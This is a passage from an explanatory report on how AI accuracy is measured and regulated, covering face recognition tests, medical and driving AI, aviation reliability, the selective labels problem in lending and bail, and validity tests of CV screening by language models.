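A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, just as a higher cut-off gave the melanoma detector fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Unlike melanoma detection, this field has settled on a way of reporting the trade-off. Testers fix the false match rate, say at one in a million, and compare products by their false non-match rate at that setting. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 defines the terms.

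The main tester of face recognition is NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes its evaluations as independent, repeatable and free to enter. Developers submit their software and never see the test photographs, which removes the most obvious kind of leakage, though a developer that submits a new version every few months may still learn a little from each score. NIST publishes the results but does not certify developers.

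*FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, restates the results NIST had published by 19 October 2026, with one algorithm for each of 451 developers. "Missed" means the false non-match rate.

| Photographs compared | False match rate fixed at | Missed, best algorithm | Missed, median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
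| Two mugshots, at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The kiosk photographs come from willing people in a partly controlled setting, but no operator checks the picture, and some faces are cropped or tilted down. As a result, the best algorithm misses about 24 times as many people as it does on visa photographs, even at a more lenient threshold. The gap between the best and the median algorithm also widens as the pictures get worse, so a buyer learns little from hearing that face recognition in general does well in NIST's tests. In March 2026, the algorithm in 112th place on border photographs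 missed 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

By the rule of three, showing that a false match rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million comparisons without a false match. Photographs of 2,500 different people can be paired in more than three million ways. The pairs are not fully independent, because each person appears in many of them, so a careful tester wants far more than 2,500 people. Some NIST collections include over a million. Few other fields get so much evidence from each labelled example.

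The labels are also unusually good, since identity is a matter of fact, but they aren't perfect. Grother attributes some of the remaining "errors" in a search of 12 million mugshots to people on file under two identities, and others to twins and siblings.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* sets binding accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System, which registers visitors from outside the EU at the Schengen border. At a false match rate of 5 in 10,000, the software must reject fewer than 1% of genuine face matches and fewer than 0.5% of genuine fingerprint matches. For searches of the whole database, the decision sets limits for fingerprints alone and for face and fingerprints together, but none for the face alone.

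The decision also sets out how to check the numbers on real travellers at least once a month. Once the usual check has confirmed a traveller's identity, the system compares the same face or fingerprints with randomly chosen records of other people, so any match must be false. It then searches the whole database twice, once without the traveller's own record, when it should find nobody, and once with it, when it should find the traveller. Border control produces its own labelled test data this way, but an unnoticed impostor would be counted as genuine, so the Commission calls the genuine comparisons "assumed". Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* reports that the system has been in use since October 2025 and recorded 66 million entries in its first six months.

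The EU's limit is not especially demanding. On visa and border photographs, the median algorithm in NIST's test misses fewer than 1% of true matches, at a false match rate 500 times lower than the EU allows. A regulator can exclude poor products without setting the threshold at the best published result.

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require biometric login systems to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower "for all demographic groups", and recommend rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users. The previous false match limit was 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change partly to better technology. The false match limit applies to impostors who make no effort to look like their victim. NIST separately recommends that systems accept fewer than 7%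 of attacks in which someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask.

**Demographic differences.** The words "all demographic groups" matter because false match rates can differ widely between groups. Grother gives the example of a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, run at a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. When it compared Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other, it made about one false match in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

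An operator can raise the threshold until the worst group is within the limit, but then the software will miss more genuine users in every group. The guidelines rule out a separate threshold for each group as infeasible. They list sex and skin tone as categories to consider, but not age, and they don't specify how finely a tester should divide people. A system could therefore meet the limit for women as a whole but fail it for older Nigerian women.

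**From matching to searching.** A shop or police force usually wants to know whether a face appears anywhere on a list. If each comparison with the N people on the list is independent:

Chance of at least one false alarm per search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ ≈ N × false match rate

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. With 5,000 names on the list, there would be about 50. Some algorithms adjust for the size of the list and don't follow this formula. The number of false alarms therefore depends on who is on the list, who walks past and which groups the software confuses, none of which a developer can know in advance.

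Poor picture quality adds to the problem. Grother shows that very low resolution can produce high similarity scores between strangers, as well as missed matches. A turned head also raises both kinds of error. A threshold chosen on good photographs can therefore let through many more false matches on a street camera. Grother also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system generated "thousands of false-positive matches". The commission banned the chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

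NIST does test video of people who aren't looking at the camera. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. In an airport-style concourse, the share of people missed fell from 35% to 5%. This test used a list of 48,000 people and a threshold that allowed ten false alarms in 48 hours of video. On television footage of celebrities, the share missed fell from 62% to 20%. The concourse footage shows only 50 actors, far too few to measure differences between demographic groups. In a separate test with long lenses and willing subjects, the algorithms could recognise people at 300 metres but did much worse at 650 metres.

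These tests come with no binding number. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that applications differ in how many false positives they can tolerate, how serious the consequences of an error are, and whether a person reviews the output. Human review can change what is being measured. If police software always returns its eight closest candidates, every search for someone who isn't in the database produces eight wrong faces, and the accuracy of the whole system depends on the officer who reviews them.

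The better testers can measure a system's performance, the less likely the AI Act's high-risk rules are to apply to it. The biometric entry in Annex III excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. It covers remote identification, such as searching for faces in the street, and these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### Medical devices

To test a diagnostic device, researchers compare its results with a reference diagnosis from a better, slower or more expensive method. The better the reference, the more strongly this comparison supports a numerical rule. References in medicine range from laboratory measurements to diagnoses of conditions that experts define differently.

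The accuracy of blood sugar readings is relatively easy to test. A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar from a sensor under the skin, and a laboratory can check the estimate against a blood sample taken at the same moment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets numerical limits in its regulation for monitors that can send their readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. For readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of the laboratory value. This means the whole confidence interval, not just the measured percentage, must be above 70%. The rule applies whether or not the monitor's software uses machine learning.

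For medical images, numerical targets tend to apply to a single product. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, tested software that detects eye damage caused by diabetes. They enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. Specialists at a separate reading centre made the reference diagnoses from wider photographs and retinal scans that the software did not receive. The trial's targets, fixed in advance, were a recall (which doctors call sensitivity) above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. However, the 95% interval for recall ran from about 82% to 91%, so its lower end was below the target. A maker of melanoma software could copy this trial's design but would need to justify different targets.

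Most AI devices reach the US market through an easier route, 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA may ask for particular kinds of test, but it has no general pass mark for diagnostic AI. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires "sufficient accuracy" for the intended purpose and makes the manufacturer state the limits of accuracy. This wording is quite close to Article 15 of the AI Act. An outside assessor reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

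**The Epic sepsis model.** Sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection, is one of the harder cases. No single test confirms it, and it can kill within days. The software company Epic supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that calculated a patient's risk from the medical record every 15 minutes. The model had not gone through FDA clearance. According to Epic's documentation, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

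Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They defined sepsis from records of infection and organ failure, and found it in 2,552 stays. AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is a coin toss. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the results were:

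| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of the cases and set off an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Changing the threshold would change the numbers in the table but not the AUROC. Retraining the model on local data might have helped, and Epic later revised the model and recommended this retraining.

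Part of the gap probably comes from how studies define sepsis and when they consider it to have begun. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. A model whose scores depend on a doctor's orders can do well in a retrospective test without giving the doctor any new information.

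**How makers test cleared devices.** The evidence on cleared devices is still patchy years after the sepsis study. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 505 of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 218 stated that none had been done. Of the 505 studies, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex. Makers may have sent the FDA more than the summaries show, but a hospital comparing two products has only the summaries.

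In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. A recall may concern a cable or a label rather than the algorithm, so this evidence is only suggestive.

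Medicine can use randomised trials, which are an excellent way to connect test scores with results in use. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which AI determined how many radiologists read each scan and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome that matters most here, cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Showing this for one product took years and a national screening programme, and the makers of most of the 903 devices will never run a comparable trial.

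### Road vehicles

A crash is easy to recognise, so automated driving has a good ground truth. The difficulty is that serious crashes are rare.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rate to beat is R = 0.0000000109 per mile. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet beats that rate takes about 3/R miles without a death:

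3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, which is closer to what a regulator would like, requires data on about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving. These estimates assume that the software stays the same throughout, but developers update it often.

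Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 3.9 million miles for injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. This is why the evidence is now much better than in 2016. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, studied driverless robotaxis in several US cities. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% rarer than for human drivers on comparable roads, though the 95% interval is wide, from 39% to 99% rarer.

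The researchers work for Waymo, and the human benchmark needs an adjustment for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police, but neither point seems likely to explain a difference of that size. But at the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so driving that far without one would be weak evidence of a lower death rate. The result also applies only to the cities, weather and roads where the cars drove.

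Crash rates can be measured only after the cars are on the road. Before that, developers and authorities rely on scenario testing. They divide driving into situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in, and vary the speeds, distances and weather. They simulate thousands of combinations and test a few of them with real cars on test tracks and public roads.

This can support a precise rule. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally required them to avoid a collision with a slower car cutting in whenever:

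Time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, the system needs about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other car must also have been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. An authority can stage this situation on a track and check whether the cars collide.

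Even if a car passes a hundred such scenarios, testers can't work out its crash rate without knowing how often each situation occurs and how much of real driving the list leaves out. A car may handle every listed cut-in but fail to respond correctly to a police officer directing traffic.

Rules for more general automated driving have therefore relied less on fixed manoeuvres. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of nonstop driving. The UN forum for vehicle regulations has been preparing a wider regulation on automated driving, which its drafters planned to put to a vote in June 2026. The draft compares the system with a "competent and careful" human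 driver and calls for a safety case from the maker (a structured argument with evidence), as well as tests and reports of incidents in use. It does not set a maximum crash rate.

### Aviation

The best-known number in aviation is the one testers are least able to check. European and US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as a probability of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

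Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred different potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives the figure of one per billion flight hours for each.

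Showing such a rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about software long before modern machine learning, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about even.

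Hardware engineers get around the problem by combining failure rates that are high enough to measure in tests. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Two copies of a program don't give the same protection, because they contain the same mistakes. Programs written by different people are better, but their failures still aren't independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

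Aviation authorities assess software by how developers wrote and checked the code, not by a measured failure rate. They require more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous, including a link from each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests. Developers can't trace requirements this way in a neural network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a replacement called "learning assurance", first in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), and then in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, its first draft rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025. These cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave the most autonomous ones for later. The developer has to:

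1. define the conditions in which the system will operate, for example the runways, weather and camera angles for a landing aid;
2. show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and keep the two sets apart;
3. estimate how well the trained model will perform on new data from the same conditions;
4. test it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, where rounding and smaller memory may change its answers.

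EASA leaves the developer to derive the model's accuracy figure from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft function. If a landing aid misplaces the runway in one image out of 1,000, no plausible amount of data will reduce that to one in a billion, so the design must include another way to catch the error, such as a radio signal or a pilot. Averaging over many images helps less than it might seem to, because fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Formal proofs may help with small networks, such as those used for collision avoidance, but networks that process camera images have far too many inputs.

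### The four fields compared

| | Face recognition | Medical devices | Road vehicles | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Identity, with few errors | From excellent (blood sugar) to disputed (sepsis) | Crashes and injuries, clear but rare | Accidents, very clear and extremely rare |
| Agreed metric | Yes, two error rates at a fixed threshold | Usually recall and specificity, but targets vary by product | Crashes per mile; for scenarios, collision or none | Failures per flight hour, for whole functions |
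| Independent tester | NIST, on hidden photographs | Sometimes a hospital or reading centre; often only the maker | Authorities for some scenarios; makers supply most other data | Authorities review the maker's evidence |
| Link from test to use | Strong at staffed borders, weak for street cameras | Strong where there is a randomised trial, which is seldom | Growing for injuries, little for deaths | Long accident record for aircraft, little for machine learning |
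| Number in the rules | Yes, for border checks and US log-ins | For a few device types | For some manoeuvres; only an indicative fatality rate | Yes, but testing alone can't show it, and none is specific to machine learning |

The best-measured uses are matching a willing traveller to a stored photograph, reading blood sugar, and braking for a car that cuts in, all of which are much narrower than the fields they belong to. In each case, testers can reproduce the conditions of use and soon check the software's output against an independent fact. Trials also cost little enough, given the error rate the rule allows, for someone other than the maker to repeat them. Aviation has the strictest numerical limit and the longest safety record, but trials to verify that limit would cost too much for an outsider to repeat, so regulators analyse the design to check whether it meets the limit.

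## Why are systems that judge people hard to score?

A border guard can find out within minutes whether face recognition software matched the right traveller, but an employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Many of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act are closer to the employer's case. The table lists one typical prediction from each of six areas.

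| Area | What the user wants to predict | What the records contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Whether an applicant would do the job well | Managers' ratings, length of employment | Everyone the employer rejected |
| Education | Whether an applicant would succeed on a course | Grades, completion | Everyone the university rejected |
| Credit | Whether an applicant would repay | Repayments and defaults | Everyone the lender rejected |
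| Public benefits | Whether a claim is wrong or fraudulent | Results of investigations | Claims that nobody investigated |
| Migration | Whether a visitor would overstay | Known overstays | Everyone who got no visa |
| Policing | Whether a person will commit a crime | Arrests and convictions | Crimes that police never detected |

Some systems in these areas are easier to test than others. Whether a borrower repaid is a plain fact, so a lender's main problem is not knowing whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Software that marks exams need not have missing cases, because a second examiner can re-mark any script.

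### Nobody sees what the rejected would have done

Suppose a lender's software assesses 1,000 applicants and accepts the 600 it predicts will repay. Of those, 540 repay and 60 default, so its predictions for accepted applicants are right 90% of the time. It predicts that the other 400 would default, but they get no loan, so the lender can't check those predictions.

| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | Correct predictions among all 1,000 | Statistical accuracy |
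|---|---|---|
| 400 | 940 | 94% |
| 300 | 840 | 84% |
| 100 | 640 | 64% |
| 0 | 540 | 54% |

The lender's records fit every row. A confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, accuracy could still be anything from 54% to 94%. The lender can't calculate the software's recall for defaulters either, because the only defaulters in its records are the ones the software missed.

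Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't learn whether that defendant would have failed to return. Similarly, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) points out that police may not learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband unless an officer decides to search them.

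Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) connect the problem to Article 15 in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They warn that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. A judgment that the level of accuracy is "appropriate" could then be wrong. The lender's software provider could truthfully report 90% accuracy on accepted applicants even if accuracy on all applicants were 54%.

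Retraining a system only on the cases it accepted can entrench its errors. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but the software favours a trait that only a tenth of them have. The lender accepts only that tenth. Because they all repay, retraining on their records makes the software rely on the trait as heavily as its design allows. Its accuracy is 100% among accepted applicants but 10% among all applicants.

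*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never happen. A tumour exists whether or not a doctor tests for it, so a later test can reveal it. But a loan that was never made has no repayment record, so testers have to estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the uncertain cases, it scores models against experts' guesses, which it calls "imperfect but clinically meaningful".

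### The recorded outcome stands in for another one

Even complete records can contain the wrong outcome. US health systems use software to choose patients for extra nursing help and appointments, and they want to find those who need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used product that instead predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, which is easier to find in insurance records.

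They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The health system automatically identified patients for enrolment in its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

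The software looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so patients with similar costs could differ in how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the cost gap, including difficulty getting to a doctor and lower trust in the health system. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

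Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. The model trained on total cost and the one trained on chronic conditions each predicted both outcomes reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The choice of outcome therefore affected patients far more than the accuracy scores would suggest.

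The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, which strengthens the finding. The product lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The provider could have reported that the product predicted cost very accurately, and an industry comparison of ten such products used cost prediction as its accuracy metric.

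Hiring software has a similar problem. A manager's rating may reflect how well an employee does the job, how much the manager likes the employee, or both. Software that reproduces the manager's preferences will score well in either case. Arrest is the usual stand-in for crime, but it depends on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose police software divides 1,000 people with past convictions into 500 at high risk and 500 at low risk. In each group, 100 people go on to commit an offence, so the scores have no predictive value. But police also use the scores to direct patrols, and officers catch 50 of the offenders in the high-risk group and only 10 in the low-risk group. A test that counts only the offenders who are caught would wrongly show that people in the high-risk group are five times as likely to offend.

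| | People who offend | People the police arrest |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 100 | 50 |
| Low-risk group | 100 | 10 |

Judged by arrests, the high-risk group appears five times as dangerous as the low-risk group, and the software has a recall of 83%. Its true recall is 50%, no better than a coin toss. If the developer retrains the software on these arrests, the new version will probably flag the same kinds of people. The strength of this effect depends on the crime. Police mostly find drug possession by looking for it, whereas people usually report a stolen car regardless of where police patrol.

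A useful prediction can also look false. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the case where predicting that a patient is at high risk of a disease leads to early treatment, which prevents the disease. If software correctly warns about 100 patients and treatment prevents the disease in 80 of them, its measured precision will be 20%, because only the 20 who fell ill count as correct predictions.

Researchers study such effects under the name "performative prediction". One of their main results is that if people react only mildly to changes in the model, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces. A different model might still do better on the different population that it would produce. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee of reaching a stable model can fail when the developer has outcome data only for accepted people.

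An algorithm's recommendations can also change the data available for scoring it, because they can influence decisions such as who is released on bail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges felt less exposed to blame for a mistake.

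### When researchers can check every prediction

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by following a fixed group of people and recording what happens to them, without acting on the predictions. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of US children and their families since birth. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams used the study's data to predict six life outcomes, and the organisers scored the predictions against answers the teams had not seen. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

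Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no questions. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 21% of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff, 23% job training and 6% an eviction. A program that answered "no" for every family would look accurate, like the one that calls every mole benign, and would score about 94% on evictions.

In this case the measurement worked well and showed that the predictions were poor. Better test methods would not have made the predictions more accurate. The result is several years old, but *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) still describes predictions of life outcomes as sometimes "surprisingly inaccurate", whether experts or algorithms make them. The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. The challenge is weaker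 evidence about credit, where a lender may have years of payment records and needs to predict only more of the same behaviour.

### Ways to fill some of the gaps

The most direct remedy is to accept some of the rejected people at random. Suppose the lender gives loans to 40 randomly chosen applicants from the 400 its software rejected, and 10 of them default. The estimated default rate among the rejected is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 38%. Accuracy over all 1,000 applicants is about 64%, and the plausible range shrinks from 54–94% to 59–69%. The lender has to absorb the losses on the ten bad loans. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, although it might do so for borderline cases.

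Employers have a strong reason to try something similar, because they usually reject far more people than lenders do. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied a large company that, according to MIT Sloan, rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs alone. They compared a conventional algorithm, which picks the applicants with the best predicted outcomes, with one that also raises the scores of applicants whose outcomes are less certain. The conventional algorithm would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%, while the other would have raised it to 24.3%.

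To estimate how well the algorithms chose, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones each algorithm would have picked. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the conventional algorithm's choices and 27% of the exploring algorithm's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices. The estimate assumes recruiters had no important information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little more than the CV. But "hired" means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so the figures don't directly measure performance at work. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotions for only a small number of people.

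Weighting also needs some accepted cases of every relevant kind. A lender that has never accepted anyone without a bank account has no such borrower to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova) argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

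Where cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can test an algorithm by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 miss court or get arrested again. The strict one releases 700, of whom 112 (16%) do. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 to whom the algorithm gave the highest risk scores. If 90 of those 200 missed court or were arrested again, the remaining 700 include 90 who did, or about 13%. The algorithm therefore does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Researchers can't use this method to score decisions about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

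*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used a related method to study a large US city where judges could override a risk tool. It used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the tool at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% overrode it no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the tool lacked. The results held under several ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

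**Matched applications.** An auditor can also write test cases with a known right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took real job advertisements and generated pairs of CVs that were alike except that one applicant had one, two or three more relevant qualifications. They asked language models to pick the better applicant or decline to choose. The table gives ranges because the results depend on which of two AI models wrote the CVs.

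| Model | Better applicant picked, one qualification apart | Better applicant picked, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the larger of those tested already did well on the easy pairs. Most errors were refusals to choose, and an employer can hand those cases to a person. Scores fell by nine points on average with real CVs from an online forum. Castleman and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient, since real applicants rarely differ so clearly. If one has the better degree and the other has more experience, the test may have no right answer.

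When two applicants were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race or sex, most models still picked one of them in more than 10% of cases. Equal treatment on such a test can also be misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some CV screeners had trouble telling relevant from irrelevant experience. Such a tool can look unbiased because it barely responds to the CV's contents.

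A tester can state a range for how many rejected applicants would have defaulted, instead of estimating what they would have done. If the lender has good evidence that between 25% and 75% of them would have defaulted, the system's accuracy lies between 64% and 84%. Valdrighi and colleagues train models for the worst case within such a range, and in a simulated lending market these models did nearly as well as models trained with every outcome known. Liu and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes build an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An authority could use such an alternative to challenge a system without knowing the system's exact accuracy.

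### Human decisions have the same gaps

Defenders of these systems can correctly reply that recruiters, loan officers and judges never learn what happened to the people they rejected either. Studies also find flaws in human judgment. Among the applicants in Li and colleagues' study who got an interview, how strongly recruiters would have favoured them had almost no relationship to whether the company hired them. *Better Together* (2025) cites research in which managers who overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of the release decisions.

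The reply is a good argument against rejecting software just because its accuracy is uncertain, but it doesn't show that any particular product is better than the people it would replace. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for testing a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

An experiment can compare human and AI interviews directly. In a trial with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and an earlier summary of the paper reports a 17% rise in the number still employed after 30 days. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so the trial shows that AI can collect useful information in an interview,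 but it doesn't show whether AI can judge applicants accurately.

Comparisons like these can justify replacing one way of deciding with another. But Article 15(3) requires providers to declare a level of accuracy, which a comparison alone doesn't establish, since software can outperform 90% of judges and still be wrong about many defendants.

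## Can language models and AI agents be scored reliably?

Castleman and colleagues tested CV screening with general language models, which can also write programs, translate contracts and summarise patient records. Accuracy in the legal sense depends on a system's intended task, and these models have no single intended task. A company that builds a CV ranker on such a model gives it one specific task, and Article 15 then applies to the ranker. But the company will probably have chosen the model for its scores on public benchmarks, which consist of quite different tasks.

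Free text is also harder to score than the output of a melanoma detector, which gives one of two answers. A patient's record has thousands of acceptable summaries, and a dangerous summary may differ from a good one only by a missing "not".

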